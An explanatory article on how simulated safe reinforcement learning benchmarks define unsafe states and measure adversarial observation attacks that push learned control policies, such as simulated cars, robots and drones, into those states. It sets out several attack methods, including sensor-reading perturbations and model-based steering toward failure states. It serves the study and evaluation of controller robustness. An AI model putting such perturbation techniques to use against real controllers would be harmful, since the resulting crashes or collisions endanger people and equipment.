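# Driving learned control policies into unsafe states: how simulated benchmarks define and measure it

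## What it means to push a learned controller into an unsafe state

A control policy is a rule that turns sensor readings into commands, such as how far to turn a wheel or how much torque to send to a joint. Engineers write some policies by hand and produce others through reinforcement learning, in which a computer adjusts a policy, usually a neural network, over many trials so that it collects more of a numerical reward. Safe reinforcement learning also requires the policy to avoid situations that its designers count as unsafe, such as collisions. A policy that avoids these situations in ordinary test runs can still enter them when somebody slightly alters its sensor readings. Researchers study such failures mostly in simulated benchmarks, which are standard sets of tasks where the software tracks the position and speed of every object and nobody gets hurt.

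### A car in a corridor

Take a simulated car in a straight corridor with a speed limit of 2 metres per second. Its designers want it to go fast, so they reward speed. (The car and its numbers are invented for illustration.)

The *state* is the full physical situation at one instant: the car's position, heading and speed. The *observation* is what the sensors measure of that state, which may be incomplete or slightly inaccurate. The *action* is the command to the throttle and steering, and the *policy* is the learned function that maps each observation to an action. After each action, the simulator computes the next state, the sensors produce a new observation, and the loop repeats. One run is an *episode*, here 200 steps long. The simulator also gives a *reward* at every step, which for this car equals its speed, and the sum of the rewards over the episode is the *return*. A car that holds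 1.9 metres per second for 200 steps earns a return of 380.

That sum does not take the speed limit into account, so a car doing 3 metres per second scores 600. The designer could subtract a penalty for each step of speeding, but would have to choose its size. With a penalty of 0.5 per step, the speeding car still scores 2.5 a step, compared with 1.9 for the car that obeys the limit. With a very large penalty, the car may learn to stand still. In *Benchmarking Safe Exploration in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2019), Ray, Achiam and Amodei argued more generally that a designer cannot work out before training which penalty will produce the level of safety they want. They added that even a penalty that produces a safe final policy does not guarantee safe behaviour during training. They proposed using a reward for the task and a separate signal, the *cost*, for safety.

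Ray and colleagues acknowledge critics' point that somebody still has to write the cost function in this approach, and that a mistake there produces an unsafe policy just as a mistake in the reward would. In a reply that is partly conjecture, they say they expect a rule such as "do not strike a human" to carry over between tasks better than a reward function does, because the rule holds whatever the robot is building.

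### Return, cost and the cost limit

The standard mathematical frame for this separation is the *constrained Markov decision process*. The researchers who use it trace it to a 1999 book by Altman, whose publisher, Routledge, describes its subject as a single controller with several objectives, such as keeping delays and losses low while keeping throughput high. In the version that safety benchmarks use, two sums describe a policy π:

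$$J_r(\pi)=\mathbb{E}_\pi\left[\sum_{t=0}^{T}\gamma^t\, r(s_t,a_t)\right] \qquad J_c(\pi)=\mathbb{E}_\pi\left[\sum_{t=0}^{T}\gamma^t\, c(s_t,a_t)\right]$$

The training problem is to find the policy with the largest $J_r$ among those for which $J_c \le d$.

Here $t$ is the step of an episode, $T$ is the last step, and $s_t$ and $a_t$ are the state and action at step $t$. The reward is $r$. The cost $c$ is never negative and rises above zero when the policy breaks a safety limit; for the car, it is 1 on every step where the speed exceeds 2 metres per second and 0 otherwise. The *discount factor* γ, between 0 and 1, makes later steps count for less. $\mathbb{E}_\pi$ means an average over all the episodes the policy might produce, since starting positions, physics and the policy's own choices can involve chance. The *cost limit* $d$ is the highest expected cost the designers will tolerate. *Constrained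 Policy Optimization* (2017) gives the definition for any number of cost functions, each with its own limit.

The most common constraint is a cap on expected discounted cost, according to Tomilin, Boustani and colleagues (2026) in *CRAX*, a benchmark of eight simulated tasks built to run quickly on graphics processors. Some researchers instead cap the probability that total cost exceeds a threshold, and others impose a limit at every step.

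The cost defined in a paper often differs from the cost it reports. Tomilin and colleagues define cost with discounting, then estimate it with undiscounted totals averaged over 128 test episodes. The gap can be large. With γ at 0.99, a speeding step at $t=100$ adds about 0.37 to the discounted cost but 1 to the undiscounted total. They call a policy safe if its undiscounted episode cost is below 25, which would permit the corridor car an average of 24 speeding steps per episode.

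"Safe" can describe either a state or a whole policy. *SafeAdapt* (2026), a paper on updating policies without losing their safety, divides all possible states into safe and unsafe regions, where a state is unsafe if a violation is under way. *On the Robustness of Safe Reinforcement Learning under Observational Perturbations* (Liu, Guo and colleagues, 2022) defines unsafe states as those with non-zero cost. Whether a policy is safe depends on the limit $d$, which a human chooses, so a policy may occasionally enter unsafe states and still count as safe. Under a stricter definition, which Ray and colleagues also describe, a policy is safe only if it never enters an unsafe state. Setting $d$ to zero is nearly equivalent, but the limits commonly used in benchmarks are usually looser.

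### Changing the readings and leaving the physics alone

Now suppose that someone tampers with the car's speedometer. An *observation perturbation* is a change to what the policy observes that leaves the true physical state as it was. Fan, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Demonstration-Guided Observation Attacks on Black-Box Safe Reinforcement Learning Controllers for Robotic Systems*, write one step of a perturbed run like this:

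$$\tilde{o}_t=o_t+\delta_t, \qquad a_t=\pi(\tilde{o}_t), \qquad s_{t+1}\sim P(\cdot\mid s_t,a_t), \qquad \|\delta_t\|_\infty\le\varepsilon$$

The tester adds a small change $\delta_t$ to the true observation $o_t$. The policy produces an action from the altered observation $\tilde{o}_t$, and the simulator's physics, $P$, then generates the next state. The last expression is the *perturbation budget*, which limits the change in each observed quantity to at most ε.

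The third expression matters most, because it contains the true state $s_t$ and not the perturbation. The adversary does not push the car, oil the floor or change the car's mass, so if the car ends up speeding, its own throttle commands took it there. *Robust Deep Reinforcement Learning against Adversarial Perturbations on State Observations* (Zhang, Chen and colleagues, 2020) works out the theory of this setting and illustrates it with a car that plans its route from a slightly wrong satellite position and drives into a wall. The paper distinguishes this setting from older research in which the adversary alters the physics itself, for instance the mass or length of a robot's parts. A policy can also fail under that kind of change, but the test is then whether a command that suited the old conditions still suits the new ones.

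Suppose the policy in the corridor has learned to hold a speedometer reading of 1.9, which is 0.1 below the limit. The tester subtracts 0.3 from the reading at every step. At a true speed of 1.9 the reading is now 1.6, so the policy opens the throttle until the reading returns to 1.9. By then the car is travelling at 2.2, and it breaks the limit on nearly every remaining step. With a budget ε of 0.05, the same method would bring the car only to 1.95, which is within the limit. It causes a violation only if ε exceeds the policy's margin of 0.1.

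Real tasks have dozens of observed quantities and no such clear margin, but ε plays the same role. Without some bound the exercise would be trivial, since a tester could feed the policy any reading at all. Zhang and colleagues therefore confine the adversary to a set of neighbouring states, close enough that the observation is inaccurate but still meaningful, like an ordinary sensor error. Fan and colleagues apply ε to the raw sensor values, before any rescaling inside the policy, so each task needs its own range. They test budgets of 0.05 to 0.20 on three tasks with simulated cars and drones, 0.01 to 0.05 on a fourth, and 0.003 to 0.007 on a road-driving map. Because ε depends on the units of the sensor values, the numbers alone are not enough to tell whether a budget of 0.05 on one task is as severe as 0.005 on another.

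How much harm can a given budget do? Liu and colleagues derive an upper bound for the simplest case, in which the adversary disturbs the observation in a single state $s$ and leaves the rest of the episode alone. The extra expected cost is then at most

$$2L\varepsilon\left(p_s C_m+\frac{\gamma\, C_m}{1-\gamma}\right)$$

$L$ measures how sharply the policy's choice of action changes as its observation shifts, and $C_m$ is the largest cost that one step can incur. $p_s$ is the highest probability, over all available actions, of landing in the unsafe set on the next step. The bound is zero when ε is zero, and also when $L$ is zero, as it would be for a policy that ignores its sensors. It is larger when the car is already close to the unsafe set. The bound is a loose estimate of actual damage, since the second term alone is 99 times $C_m$ when γ is 0.99. It is useful for identifying what the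 damage depends on. The designer can influence two of these factors, the smoothness of the policy and its distance from the unsafe set.

### Unsafe-state induction and the older aim of lowering return

*Unsafe-state induction* means causing a policy to enter the unsafe set when, without the perturbation, it would have stayed out or entered less often. The definition therefore requires a comparison with *clean runs*, which are episodes without any perturbation. If a car speeds for half of every clean run and half of every perturbed one, its speeding is no evidence that the perturbation had an effect. Liu and colleagues measure an attack's effectiveness as the expected cost with the perturbation minus the expected cost without it. Fan and colleagues use the same difference with undiscounted costs, and they freeze the policy first so that further learning cannot affect the result.

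Liu and colleagues count an attack as effective if it increases the cost at all, so an attack can succeed without pushing the policy over its cost limit. Suppose the tester briefly lowers the car's measured speed, and the car speeds for ten steps where it used to speed for none. The perturbation has induced unsafe states, but the episode cost is 10, well under a limit of 25. A careful tester reports both the increase and whether the policy crossed its limit.

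Early research on attacking learned policies measured lost reward rather than safety costs. Huang, Papernot and colleagues (2017) describe *Adversarial Attacks on Neural Network Policies* as the first work to disturb a trained policy at test time. They used four Atari video games and measured the damage as the fall in average return over ten plays. Their method, borrowed from image recognition, shifts each pixel in the direction that most reduces the network's preference for its top-ranked action. With pixel values scaled from 0 to 1, a change of at most 0.001 per pixel often cut the score by half or more, even though the altered image was identical to the original once stored in the usual 8-bit format. Later that year, *Delving into adversarial attacks on deep policies* (2017) found that such aimed perturbations worked at far lower strength than random noise on the game Pong. *Robust Deep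 Reinforcement Learning with Adversarial Attacks* (2017) extended these attacks to continuous control, where a policy sets torques rather than pressing buttons, again using an objective designed to degrade performance.

The idea of steering a policy to a particular state dates from the same year. *Tactics of Adversarial Attack on Deep Reinforcement Learning Agents* (Lin, Hong and colleagues, 2017) stated the prevailing view that the success of an attack on a policy is the amount of reward it takes away, then proposed an "enchanting attack" that instead aims to bring the policy to a chosen target state. The adversary uses a video-prediction model to forecast what the game screen will show after a given series of actions, and searches 2,000 candidate series at a time for one that should end near the target. It then alters the current screen image so that the policy chooses the first action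 of that series. After that action, the adversary plans again from the new state.

In three of five Atari games, this technique brought the policy to its target more than 70% of the time when the target lay within 40 steps. It did worse in the two games with many randomly moving enemies, where the video predictions were less accurate. Lin and colleagues suggested that it could also make a self-driving car hit a chosen obstacle, but they did not test this. They generated their targets by taking random actions and recording where the game ended up, so the targets were arbitrary and involved no danger. The experiment is good evidence that an adversary can steer a policy through its observations, but only indirect evidence about safety. Driving a policy into an unsafe state is easier in that any state in the unsafe set will do, but harder in that a well-trained policy has learned to avoid all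 of them.

For some time, attacks were usually measured by how much return the policy lost. Zhang and colleagues (2020) still defined the strongest adversary as the one that minimises expected reward. Weng and colleagues (2020), in *Toward Evaluating Robustness of Deep Reinforcement Learning with Continuous Control*, judged attacks on simulated walkers and other bodies both by how far performance degraded and by whether the body reached unsafe states. *Robust Deep Reinforcement Learning Through Adversarial Attacks and Training* (2024), a survey, writes these two aims as separate optimisation problems. An untargeted adversary minimises the policy's reward, while a targeted one maximises a reward of its own, which might be given when a vehicle crashes. *RAT* (2024) argues that considering only reward overlooks specific dangerous behaviours, and gives the example of a robot manipulated into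 colliding with a bomb.

When the corridor car's speedometer reads 0.3 too low, the car breaks the speed limit for almost the whole episode, but its return rises from 380 to about 440. A tester who looked only at return would record an improvement.

Anyone who claims that a perturbation drove a policy into danger has to settle which states are unsafe, how to score visits to them, whether the perturbation caused those visits, and what the return adds once the rest is known. Researchers more or less have to answer these questions in that order, because they can't score visits before defining the unsafe set, or compare perturbed runs with clean ones before they have a score.

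## Defining unsafe states by limits on position, speed and contact

The commonest way to specify unsafe states is to set a limit on something the simulator already tracks. After each action, a short function compares one or more of the new positions, speeds or contacts with a fixed limit and returns the cost for that step. In symbols, the unsafe set that Liu and colleagues use is

$$\mathcal{S}_c=\{s'\in\mathcal{S} : c(s,a,s')>0\}$$

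where $s$ is the state before the action $a$, and $s'$ is the state after it. A state that costs 0.01 belongs to the set as fully as one that costs 1. The formula also lets the cost depend on the earlier state and the action, so strictly speaking the same $s'$ could be unsafe after one action and safe after another. For limits on position and speed this makes no difference, because $s'$ alone settles whether the policy broke the limit.

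The function uses the true state, so tampering with the corridor car's speedometer does not hide its speeding. A policy can also incur a cost for something its sensors did not detect. *Safety-Gymnasium* (Ji, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) reports that a simulated lidar (a laser range sensor) in an older benchmark, Safety Gym, could not detect low-lying objects. A robot that relied on this lidar could run into such an object without detecting it, and the simulator would still count the contact.

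### Safety Gym and its successors

Many current rules descend from Safety Gym, which Ray and colleagues released in 2019 with three robots and three tasks. The robots had to reach goals, press buttons or push a box while avoiding objects around them. By default, the cost of a step was either 0 or 1, however many things the robot hit. Ji and colleagues built Safety-Gymnasium as its successor, with more robots and tasks, including a set of tasks where a simulated body earns reward for running but has to stay under a speed limit. For a body that moves on a plane, the rule is

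$$v=\sqrt{v_x^2+v_y^2}, \qquad c=\mathbf{1}[\,v>v_{\text{limit}}\,]$$

The symbol $\mathbf{1}[\cdot]$ equals 1 when the statement in brackets is true and 0 otherwise. $v_x$ and $v_y$ are the speeds along the two axes of the plane. For a body that can only move along a line, $v$ is $|v_x|$. Running too fast counts the same in any direction, including backwards. Each body has its own speed limit. For the four-legged Ant it is 2.62 metres per second, according to Tomilin and colleagues, who use the same figure in CRAX.

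The other rules in Safety-Gymnasium concern objects and places. The robot incurs a cost when it enters a *hazard*, which is a risky area, or touches a *pillar*, which is a large cylinder. *Vases* represent fragile objects, so touching or moving one also incurs a cost. The designer sets no separate threshold for these rules because the edge of the object or area is the limit.

In the Circle task, the robot earns reward for moving around a circle whose sides extend past the boundary walls of the permitted region. Crossing a wall outward incurs a cost, which Ji and colleagues write as $c=\mathbf{1}[\,|x|>x_{\text{lim}}\,]$, where $x$ is the robot's sideways position and $x_{\text{lim}}$ is a task setting. In CRAX's version of Circle, the boundary lies at ±1.125 on the easiest level and ±0.975 on the hardest. A policy that ignores cost will follow the whole circle. Tomilin and colleagues show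 one such policy staying outside the boundary for an entire episode.

Bullet-Safety-Gym, a separate benchmark from 2022, has its own Circle task and a corridor task called Run, both with simulated cars and drones. Fan and colleagues used these costs in their 2026 experiments:

$$c^{\text{Circle}}=\mathbf{1}[\,|x|>6\,], \qquad c^{\text{Run}}=\min\{1,\ \mathbf{1}[\,|y|>2\,]+\mathbf{1}[\,v>1.5\,]\}$$

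In Run, $y$ is the distance from the middle of the corridor and $v$ is the speed in the horizontal plane. The minimum caps the cost at 1, so a car that has left the corridor and is speeding gets no higher cost than one that is only speeding. A tester therefore has to check the recorded positions and speeds to find out which limit the policy broke.

A limit can also apply to the command. Safe-control-gym, another 2022 benchmark, covers a robot's inputs as well as its states, and Ji and colleagues note that users can specify constraints and inject disturbances through its configuration system. An input limit caps, for example, the force a policy may request. The action in $c(s,a,s')$ matters here because a request can violate the limit even though the next state may look normal.

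### Binary and graded cost

All the formulas so far are *binary* and show only whether the policy broke the limit on that step. A *graded* cost also rises with the size of the violation. CRAX uses both kinds across five types of constraint.

| Constraint | Cost on one step | Kind |
|---|---|---|
| Hazards | Solid obstacle: a fixed amount on contact. Round zone: $c_{\text{prox}}\max(0,\,1-d/r)$ | Binary for obstacles, graded for round zones |
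| Speed | $w\,\mathbf{1}[v>\tau]$ | Binary by default |
| Height | $w\max(0,\,h-h_{\max})/\delta$ | Graded |
| Foot contact | $\beta$ for each restricted foot on the floor | Binary for each foot |
| Boundary | $c_b\,\mathbf{1}[\text{outside}]$ | Binary |

The weights $c_{\text{prox}}$, $w$, $\beta$ and $c_b$ are fixed, and δ scales the excess height. In a round zone, $d$ is the robot's distance from the centre and $r$ is the radius, so the cost is zero at the edge, half its maximum midway to the centre, and greatest at the centre. The speed limit is τ and the height limit is $h_{\max}$.

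CRAX uses different rules for how cost depends on depth inside a hazard. Some of its hazard zones are square in shape and have the same cost throughout. In its Pathway task, where a walking body has to place its feet between hazards, Tomilin and colleagues calculate the cost from the square of the depth. A foot halfway to the centre therefore incurs a quarter of the maximum cost, and a foot a tenth of the way in incurs a hundredth.

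Binary costs in CRAX can also add up within a single step. In the Lift task, a six-legged body has to walk while keeping certain feet off the ground, two at the easiest level and four at the hardest. If two restricted feet touch the ground at once, the cost for that step is twice what it would be for one. Under Safety Gym's default setting, the cost would be 1 in both cases.

The effect of this choice is easiest to see on a single run. Suppose the corridor car's speed over six steps is as follows, in metres per second. The graded cost uses an optional CRAX formula with its weight set to 1, so it equals the excess over the speed limit.

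| Step | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Speed | 1.8 | 1.9 | 2.1 | 2.6 | 2.2 | 1.7 | |
| Binary cost, limit 2.0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 3 |
| Graded cost, limit 2.0 | 0 | 0 | 0.1 | 0.6 | 0.2 | 0 | 0.9 |
| Binary cost, limit 2.5 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Graded cost, limit 2.5 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.1 | 0 | 0 | 0.1 |

For a given limit, both formulas mark the same steps as unsafe, so grading changes only how much each unsafe step counts. Moving the limit changes which states are unsafe, so at a limit of 2.5, two of the three violations disappear even though the car drove exactly as before.

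Binary and graded costs can rank policies in opposite orders. A car that exceeds the speed limit by 0.1 for 20 steps has a binary cost of 20 and a graded cost of 2, while a car that exceeds it by 3 for two steps has a binary cost of 2 and a graded cost of 6. The choice of formula therefore determines whether long, mild speeding counts as worse than brief, severe speeding.

This choice also affects what a perturbation test can detect. If a policy already speeds on every step of its clean runs, a perturbation that doubles its speed would raise the graded cost but not the binary one. Ji and colleagues criticize Safety Gym's binary costs for a similar reason. They think, for example, that knocking a vase gently and sending it flying should incur different costs. They add that when a robot breaks several limits at once, a total cost of 1 doesn't show the learning algorithm that more than one was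 broken.

A binary cost is easier to interpret than a graded one. If each violating step costs 1, the total is the number of violating steps, whereas a graded total depends on the weights and the units of measurement. With the graded cost, the corridor car could exceed its speed limit by 0.1 for all 200 steps of an episode and still have a total cost of only 20, below the usual limit of 25. The same drive has a binary cost of 200, well over the limit.

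### Where the limits come from

Some simulated benchmarks define unsafe states by joint angle. In one set of Safety-Gymnasium tasks, two robotic hands throw and catch a ball, and a forefinger joint that can swing 20 degrees either way counts as unsafe beyond 10. A stricter version also limits two more joints, which can bend from 0 to 90 degrees but have to stay between 22.5 and 67.5. Each permitted band is exactly the middle half of the joint's range, which suggests a convenient choice more than a measurement of what a finger can bear. An engineer with a real machine would probably start from physical tolerance, such as the angle at which a joint begins to strain.

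Tomilin and colleagues instead base their speed limits on the speed that an unconstrained policy reaches with the same body. The limit equals that speed on the easiest level, then falls to three quarters and to half of it. For the Ant, this gives 2.62, 1.97 and 1.31 metres per second. The easiest limit is 3.21 for the HalfCheetah, a two-legged runner, and 0.74 for the one-legged Hopper, so a speed of 1 metre per second is unsafe for the Hopper but well within bounds for the HalfCheetah. Setting limits this way makes the task demanding for every body, but the limits don't measure what a collision at that speed would do.

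A limit of this kind also depends on how well the reference policy was trained. On the easiest level, the limit equals the unconstrained speed. When Tomilin and colleagues trained the simulated Humanoid on that level with PPO, a standard learning method that ignores cost, its average episode cost was still 1,153 in episodes of up to 2,000 steps, so their new policies evidently ran faster than whatever had set the limit.

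Fan and colleagues derived one limit from the policy they were testing. They drove a small wheeled robot around an indoor track and counted a step as a violation if its forward speed exceeded 0.36 metres per second or its turning rate exceeded 0.85 radians per second. They set the turning limit at the 95th percentile of turning rates in clean runs and applied it only when scoring, so about one clean step in twenty broke it. The clean policy broke the speed limit on 4.2% of steps, and its total violation rate with both limits was 9.0%. This is a sensible way to detect turning that is unusual for this robot, but it is weaker as a definition of danger, since a policy that habitually swerved would be given a looser limit.

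The effect of moving a limit depends on how close the policy's ordinary behaviour comes to it. CRAX's Height task asks the Humanoid to move forward under an imaginary low ceiling. With the ceiling at 1.30 metres, PPO, which does not take safety into account, had an average cost of 20.2 and passed the usual cost limit of 25. With the ceiling at 1.15 metres, its cost was 52.1 and it failed. Changing the cost limit, by contrast, does not change which states count as unsafe.

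Comparing results across limits can mislead if the policies also differ. In the Humanoid's speed task, PPO's average cost fell from 1,153 to 607 when the speed limit was halved. A tighter limit cannot reduce the cost of a fixed run, so the drop must come from the policies, which Tomilin and colleagues trained separately for each level. Those trained on the hardest level also earned less than half the reward. Scoring the same recorded runs under both limits, as in the speed trace above, would isolate the effect of the limit.

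### Dangers that carry no cost

A cost function covers only the limits that its designer wrote into it. In their driving test, Fan and colleagues used one map from MetaDrive, a driving simulator, with the cost

$$c^{\text{MetaDrive}}=\mathbf{1}[\,v>10\ \text{km/h}\,]$$

Speeding was the only violation. Collisions and leaving the road ended the episode but added no cost. A car that hit a barrier at 9 kilometres per hour would finish with a cost of zero, so the formal definition does not count that crash as unsafe. A car that drove along an empty road at 11 kilometres per hour for all 1,001 steps would finish with a cost of 1,001.

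Fan and colleagues recorded crashes and road departures separately from the cost, which in this test measured only speed. A policy that crashes early can therefore have a low cost, so the cost alone doesn't show whether a policy is safe. On the physical robot, they did penalize leaving the track, by counting every step on which the robot could no longer drive as a violation.

Other cost definitions also leave out unsafe events. In CRAX's speed tasks, an episode ends when the Humanoid's torso drops below a set height, which normally means that it has fallen, but the cost formula includes only speed. The Pathway task adds an extra cost for falling. In the Push task, where the robot must move a block to a goal, only the robot's own contact with hazards counts, and the block can pass through them freely. This rule is harmless if the block represents an empty box, but if it represented a patient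 on a trolley, the cost would leave out the patient's collisions with hazards, which would be the most important accidents in the task.

Even when a rule covers the right event, the simulator may detect that event only approximately. In one CRAX task, a two-part arm reaches for a target over a surface with hazards. The simulator computes the cost from the true state, but it checks for overlap with a hazard only at separate points along the arm, so it would miss an overlap that fell between two points.

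A tester should therefore read the cost function and the termination rules together. An event may carry a cost, end the episode, do both or do neither. It is in the unsafe set only if it carries a cost, so a perturbation that causes other events can leave the reported cost unchanged.

### Broken rules and real damage

One objection to all these definitions is that a policy can break a rule without causing harm. The corridor car does no harm at 2.1 metres per second if the corridor is empty, and a robot that brushes a vase incurs a cost even if the vase stays upright. Graded costs don't fully answer this objection, because they measure how far a robot is inside a hazard zone, and nobody has shown how that distance relates to injury or repair bills.

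Wagner, Kanwar and Ong (2025), in *SB-TRPO*, accept a positive cost limit where cost represents something like wear and tear or battery use, since a machine can tolerate some of either. Where any cost represents a catastrophe, such as a robot striking a person, they argue that it makes no sense to set an acceptable amount, and they adopt the stricter definition of a safe policy as one that never visits unsafe states. They also argue that a positive limit such as 25 confuses the problem statement with a setting that researchers adjust to make an algorithm work.

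The cost functions don't determine whether contacts and speeding should count as catastrophes or be tolerated in small amounts. Wagner and colleagues treat them as catastrophes and test their zero-cost method on tasks from Safety-Gymnasium, while Ji and colleagues allowed a cost of 25 on the same benchmark. There would be less room for this disagreement if contact with a vase measured damage.

Limits on position, speed and contact are easy to measure and compare. A simulator can check a speed or a position at every step without anyone judging what happened. A damage score would require an agreed model of how an impact affects a vase, a finger or a bystander, and two laboratories with different models would get different results from the same run. With a common rule, Ji and colleagues could compare 16 learning algorithms across 54 environments.

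Setting the same speed limit for a standard simulated body can produce similar results in different software. Tomilin and colleagues trained the Ant under a limit of 2.62 metres per second in both CRAX and Safety-Gymnasium, which handle contacts differently, using separate versions of the learning method. In both simulators, the policies reached a return close to 3,000 with a cost that hovered around the limit of 25, although CRAX's policies learned faster and overshot the cost limit less.

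Tomilin and colleagues warn against comparing scores on CRAX's navigation tasks with published Safety-Gymnasium scores, because they added more hazards and changed the hazards' shapes. Tasks with the same name, such as "Goal" or "Circle", may therefore have different unsafe sets.

The reply is convincing for comparing policies, but it doesn't answer the objection for anyone who wants to call a policy dangerous. A rise in cost shows that a policy broke a stated limit more often or, with a graded cost, by a wider margin. To show harm, a tester also needs independent evidence that the limit lies near the point where damage starts. A limit copied from a runner's usual speed or the middle half of a joint's range doesn't provide that evidence.

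## Defining unsafe states by a target, a logical formula or a learned judgement

Many simulated tasks provide a reward but no cost signal, so a tester has to define unsafe states in some other way. The same problem arises when a per-step limit misses what matters, such as how long a car speeds or whether a robot's movements alarm people nearby. A tester can pick an example of a failed state, write a logical formula about the whole run, or train a model on human choices or recorded behaviour to judge states.

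### Target states

A *target state* is one concrete failure, such as a walking robot lying on the floor, and the adversary tries to bring the policy as close to it as possible. Weng and colleagues first trained a model to predict how the simulated body would move, then used its predictions to choose perturbations that brought the body closer to a failure state. They tested this method on Cartpole (a cart that balances a pole), Fish, Walker and Humanoid, and reported that it degraded performance and drove policies to unsafe states much more effectively and efficiently than attacks without such a model.

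Pham, Nguyen and colleagues (2022), in *Attacking C-MARL More Effectively*, applied the idea to teams of learned policies that share one reward. In most of their tasks the team controls a single simulated body. Four policies each move one leg of the Ant, for example. For a single policy, their method reduces to

$$\min_{\delta}\ d(\hat{s}_{t+1},\,s_{\text{fail}}) \qquad \text{where}\quad \hat{s}_{t+1}=f\big(s_t,\ \pi(s_t+\delta)\big),\quad \|\delta\|_p\le\varepsilon$$

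Here $s_{\text{fail}}$ is the target, $d$ is a distance measure, and $f$ is the learned model of the physics. The adversary starts from a random perturbation, computes the action the policy would take, and predicts the next state. It then adjusts the perturbation to reduce the predicted distance and repeats the process a fixed number of times. The model $f$ receives the true state $s_t$ because the perturbation affects the physics only through the action.

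Pham and colleagues had no general procedure for choosing the target, so they set it by hand based on what they knew about each body. They set the Walker's target height to zero. The simulator ends an episode once the Walker falls below a certain height, so the adversary never has to reach zero. For the HalfCheetah and the Ant, they set the target forward or horizontal speed to zero, since these bodies earn reward by moving.

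A robot that stands still has failed at its task, but it isn't necessarily in danger. In the speed-limited versions of the same tasks, standing still guarantees a cost of zero. An adversary that tries to make the Ant stand still would therefore steer it away from the states that Safety-Gymnasium and CRAX count as unsafe.

Pham and colleagues also propose a way to find a target without knowing what each number in the state means. They record many steps, some from the trained policies and some from random actions, and use the state that followed the lowest-reward step as the target. In the simulated-body tasks, this learned target lowered team reward at least as much as the hand-set one.

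This method has the same weakness, since it chooses the target by low reward and uses no information about safety. The corridor car's reward is its speed, so the lowest-reward step is one where the car stands still, and the adversary would learn to stop the car. The method would identify a dangerous state only in a task where dangerous states also have the lowest reward, as they might for a walker that earns nothing once it has fallen. The target also comes from a single step out of as many as a million, so one odd recording could determine it.

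The experiments measured lost team reward, not safety violations. With a budget of 0.05 on the Ant, the attack reduced reward by 66% more on average than an adapted earlier attack that trains a separate adversarial policy. The reduction was about six times that from Gaussian noise and nine times that from uniform noise. In one recorded run, the Ant flipped over and the episode ended after 440 steps, while the other attacks failed against the same leg. Flipping over is a plausible safety failure, but the hand-set target for the Ant specifies only speed, and a single run doesn't show how often this happened.

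One of these experiments suggests that distance to a target is an imperfect guide even to lost reward. At each step, Pham and colleagues tried every possible choice of which policies to perturb and kept the one with the smallest predicted distance to the target. In most cases this reduced reward less than perturbing the most damaging fixed choice of policies throughout the episode. The distance measures progress over only one step, and minimizing it at each step need not produce the lowest reward over the whole episode.

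Using distance also causes a problem when a tester wants to count unsafe states. A body almost never lands exactly on the target, so the tester has to choose a tolerance κ and treat every state with $d(s,s_{\text{fail}})\le\kappa$ as unsafe. Suppose the corridor car must not exceed 2 metres per second or touch the end wall, and the tester's target is a car hitting the wall at 3 metres per second. The table gives the straight-line distance from the target for three states.

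| Speed (m/s) | Gap to wall (m) | Unsafe? | Distance, gap in metres | Distance, gap in centimetres |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.9 | 0.9 | No | 1.42 | 90 |
| 3.0 | 1.5 | Yes, speeding | 1.50 | 150 |
| 1.0 | 0 | Yes, contact | 2.00 | 2 |

With the gap in metres, the one safe state is nearest to the target, so any tolerance that includes either unsafe state also includes the safe one. If the tester measures the gap in centimetres, the order of distances changes, and a tolerance of 10 would include the contact but not the speeding. Rescaling each quantity would help with the units, but a region around one point still can't represent two separate dangers, so the tester would need several targets or a rule.

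A target works better as a goal for the adversary when the failure is easy to recognise. *Characterizing Attacks on Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2019) used an overturned one-legged Hopper and a car off the road, and measured the straight-line distance to those states. Its adversary reached them by changing the physics, so the results provide little evidence about perturbed observations. These targets are closer to what most people would call dangerous than a body standing still or the arbitrary game screens that Lin and colleagues used in 2017.

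### Rules about a whole run

Some dangers depend on the order and duration of events. A designer might accept that the corridor car will sometimes exceed its limit, provided that it returns to 2 metres per second or less within 2 seconds. *Signal temporal logic* is a formal language for such rules. It combines simple comparisons, such as $v\le 2$, with "and", "or" and "not", and with two operators for time. $G_{[a,b]}$ requires a condition to hold at every moment between $a$ and $b$ seconds from now, and $F_{[a,b]}$ requires it to hold at some moment in that interval. The designer's rule becomes

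$$\varphi = G\big(v>2 \ \rightarrow\ F_{[0,2]}\,(v\le 2)\big)$$

or, in words: at every moment of the run, if the car is over the limit, then at some point in the next 2 seconds it is back within it.

Besides a yes-or-no answer, the logic gives each run a *robustness value*, ρ, which is positive when the run satisfies the rule and negative when it breaks it. The calculation starts from the margin on each simple comparison and works outwards:

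- For $v\le 2$ at time $t$, the value is $2-v(t)$.
- "Not" reverses the sign.
- "And" takes the smaller of two values, and "or" takes the larger.
- $G$ takes the smallest value over its interval, and $F$ takes the largest.

"If A then B" means the same as "not A, or B", so its value is the larger of B's value and the negative of A's value. In this example, the 2-second interval includes the present moment, so the value at each time $t$ simplifies to 2 minus the slowest speed between $t$ and $t+2$. The value of the whole run is the smallest of these values.

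Suppose a recorder samples the car's true speed once a second.

| Time (s) | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Speed (m/s) | 1.8 | 2.3 | 2.6 | 1.9 | 2.2 | 2.4 | 2.1 | 1.7 |
| Slowest speed in the next 2 s | 1.8 | 1.9 | 1.9 | 1.9 | 2.1 | 1.7 | – | – |
| Value at that time | 0.2 | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.1 | −0.1 | 0.3 | – | – |

The last two columns are blank because their 2-second intervals run past the end of the recording. The smallest value is −0.1, so the run breaks the rule. The car first exceeds the limit at 1 second and returns within it at 3 seconds, just in time. It exceeds the limit again at 4 seconds, is still over it at 6 seconds, and returns only at 7. The car reaches its highest speed, 2.6, during the first burst, which the rule allows because it is short.

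No cost that depends only on the current speed can express this rule. If the same eight speeds are reordered as 2.3, 2.6, 1.9, 2.2, 2.4, 1.8, 2.1, 1.7, the car now returns to the limit within 2 seconds each time, and the robustness value is +0.1. Any cost that scores each speed separately would still give the two runs the same undiscounted total, because they contain the same speeds. The binary total, for example, is 5 in both cases. A designer can instead have the simulator track how long the car has been speeding and assign a cost once that timer passes 2 seconds. The timer becomes part of the state, and each additional rule may need another timer.

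The robustness value also helps an adversary search. A binary cost stays at zero until the first violation, so it doesn't show which perturbations come close to causing one. If one perturbation lowers ρ from 0.5 to 0.1 and another leaves it at 0.5, the adversary can choose to develop the first further, even though neither has caused a violation yet.

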